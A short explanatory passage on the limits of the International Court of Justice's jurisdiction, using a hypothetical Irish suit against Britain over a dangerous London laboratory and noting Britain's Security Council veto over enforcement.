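The International Court of Justice can issue a binding judgment only if one state sues another and both have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China has not given general acceptance either. Britain has, with exceptions, so a country such as Ireland could in principle sue it over a dangerous laboratory in London. If Britain lost and refused to comply, Ireland could turn to the UN Security Council, where Britain has a veto.
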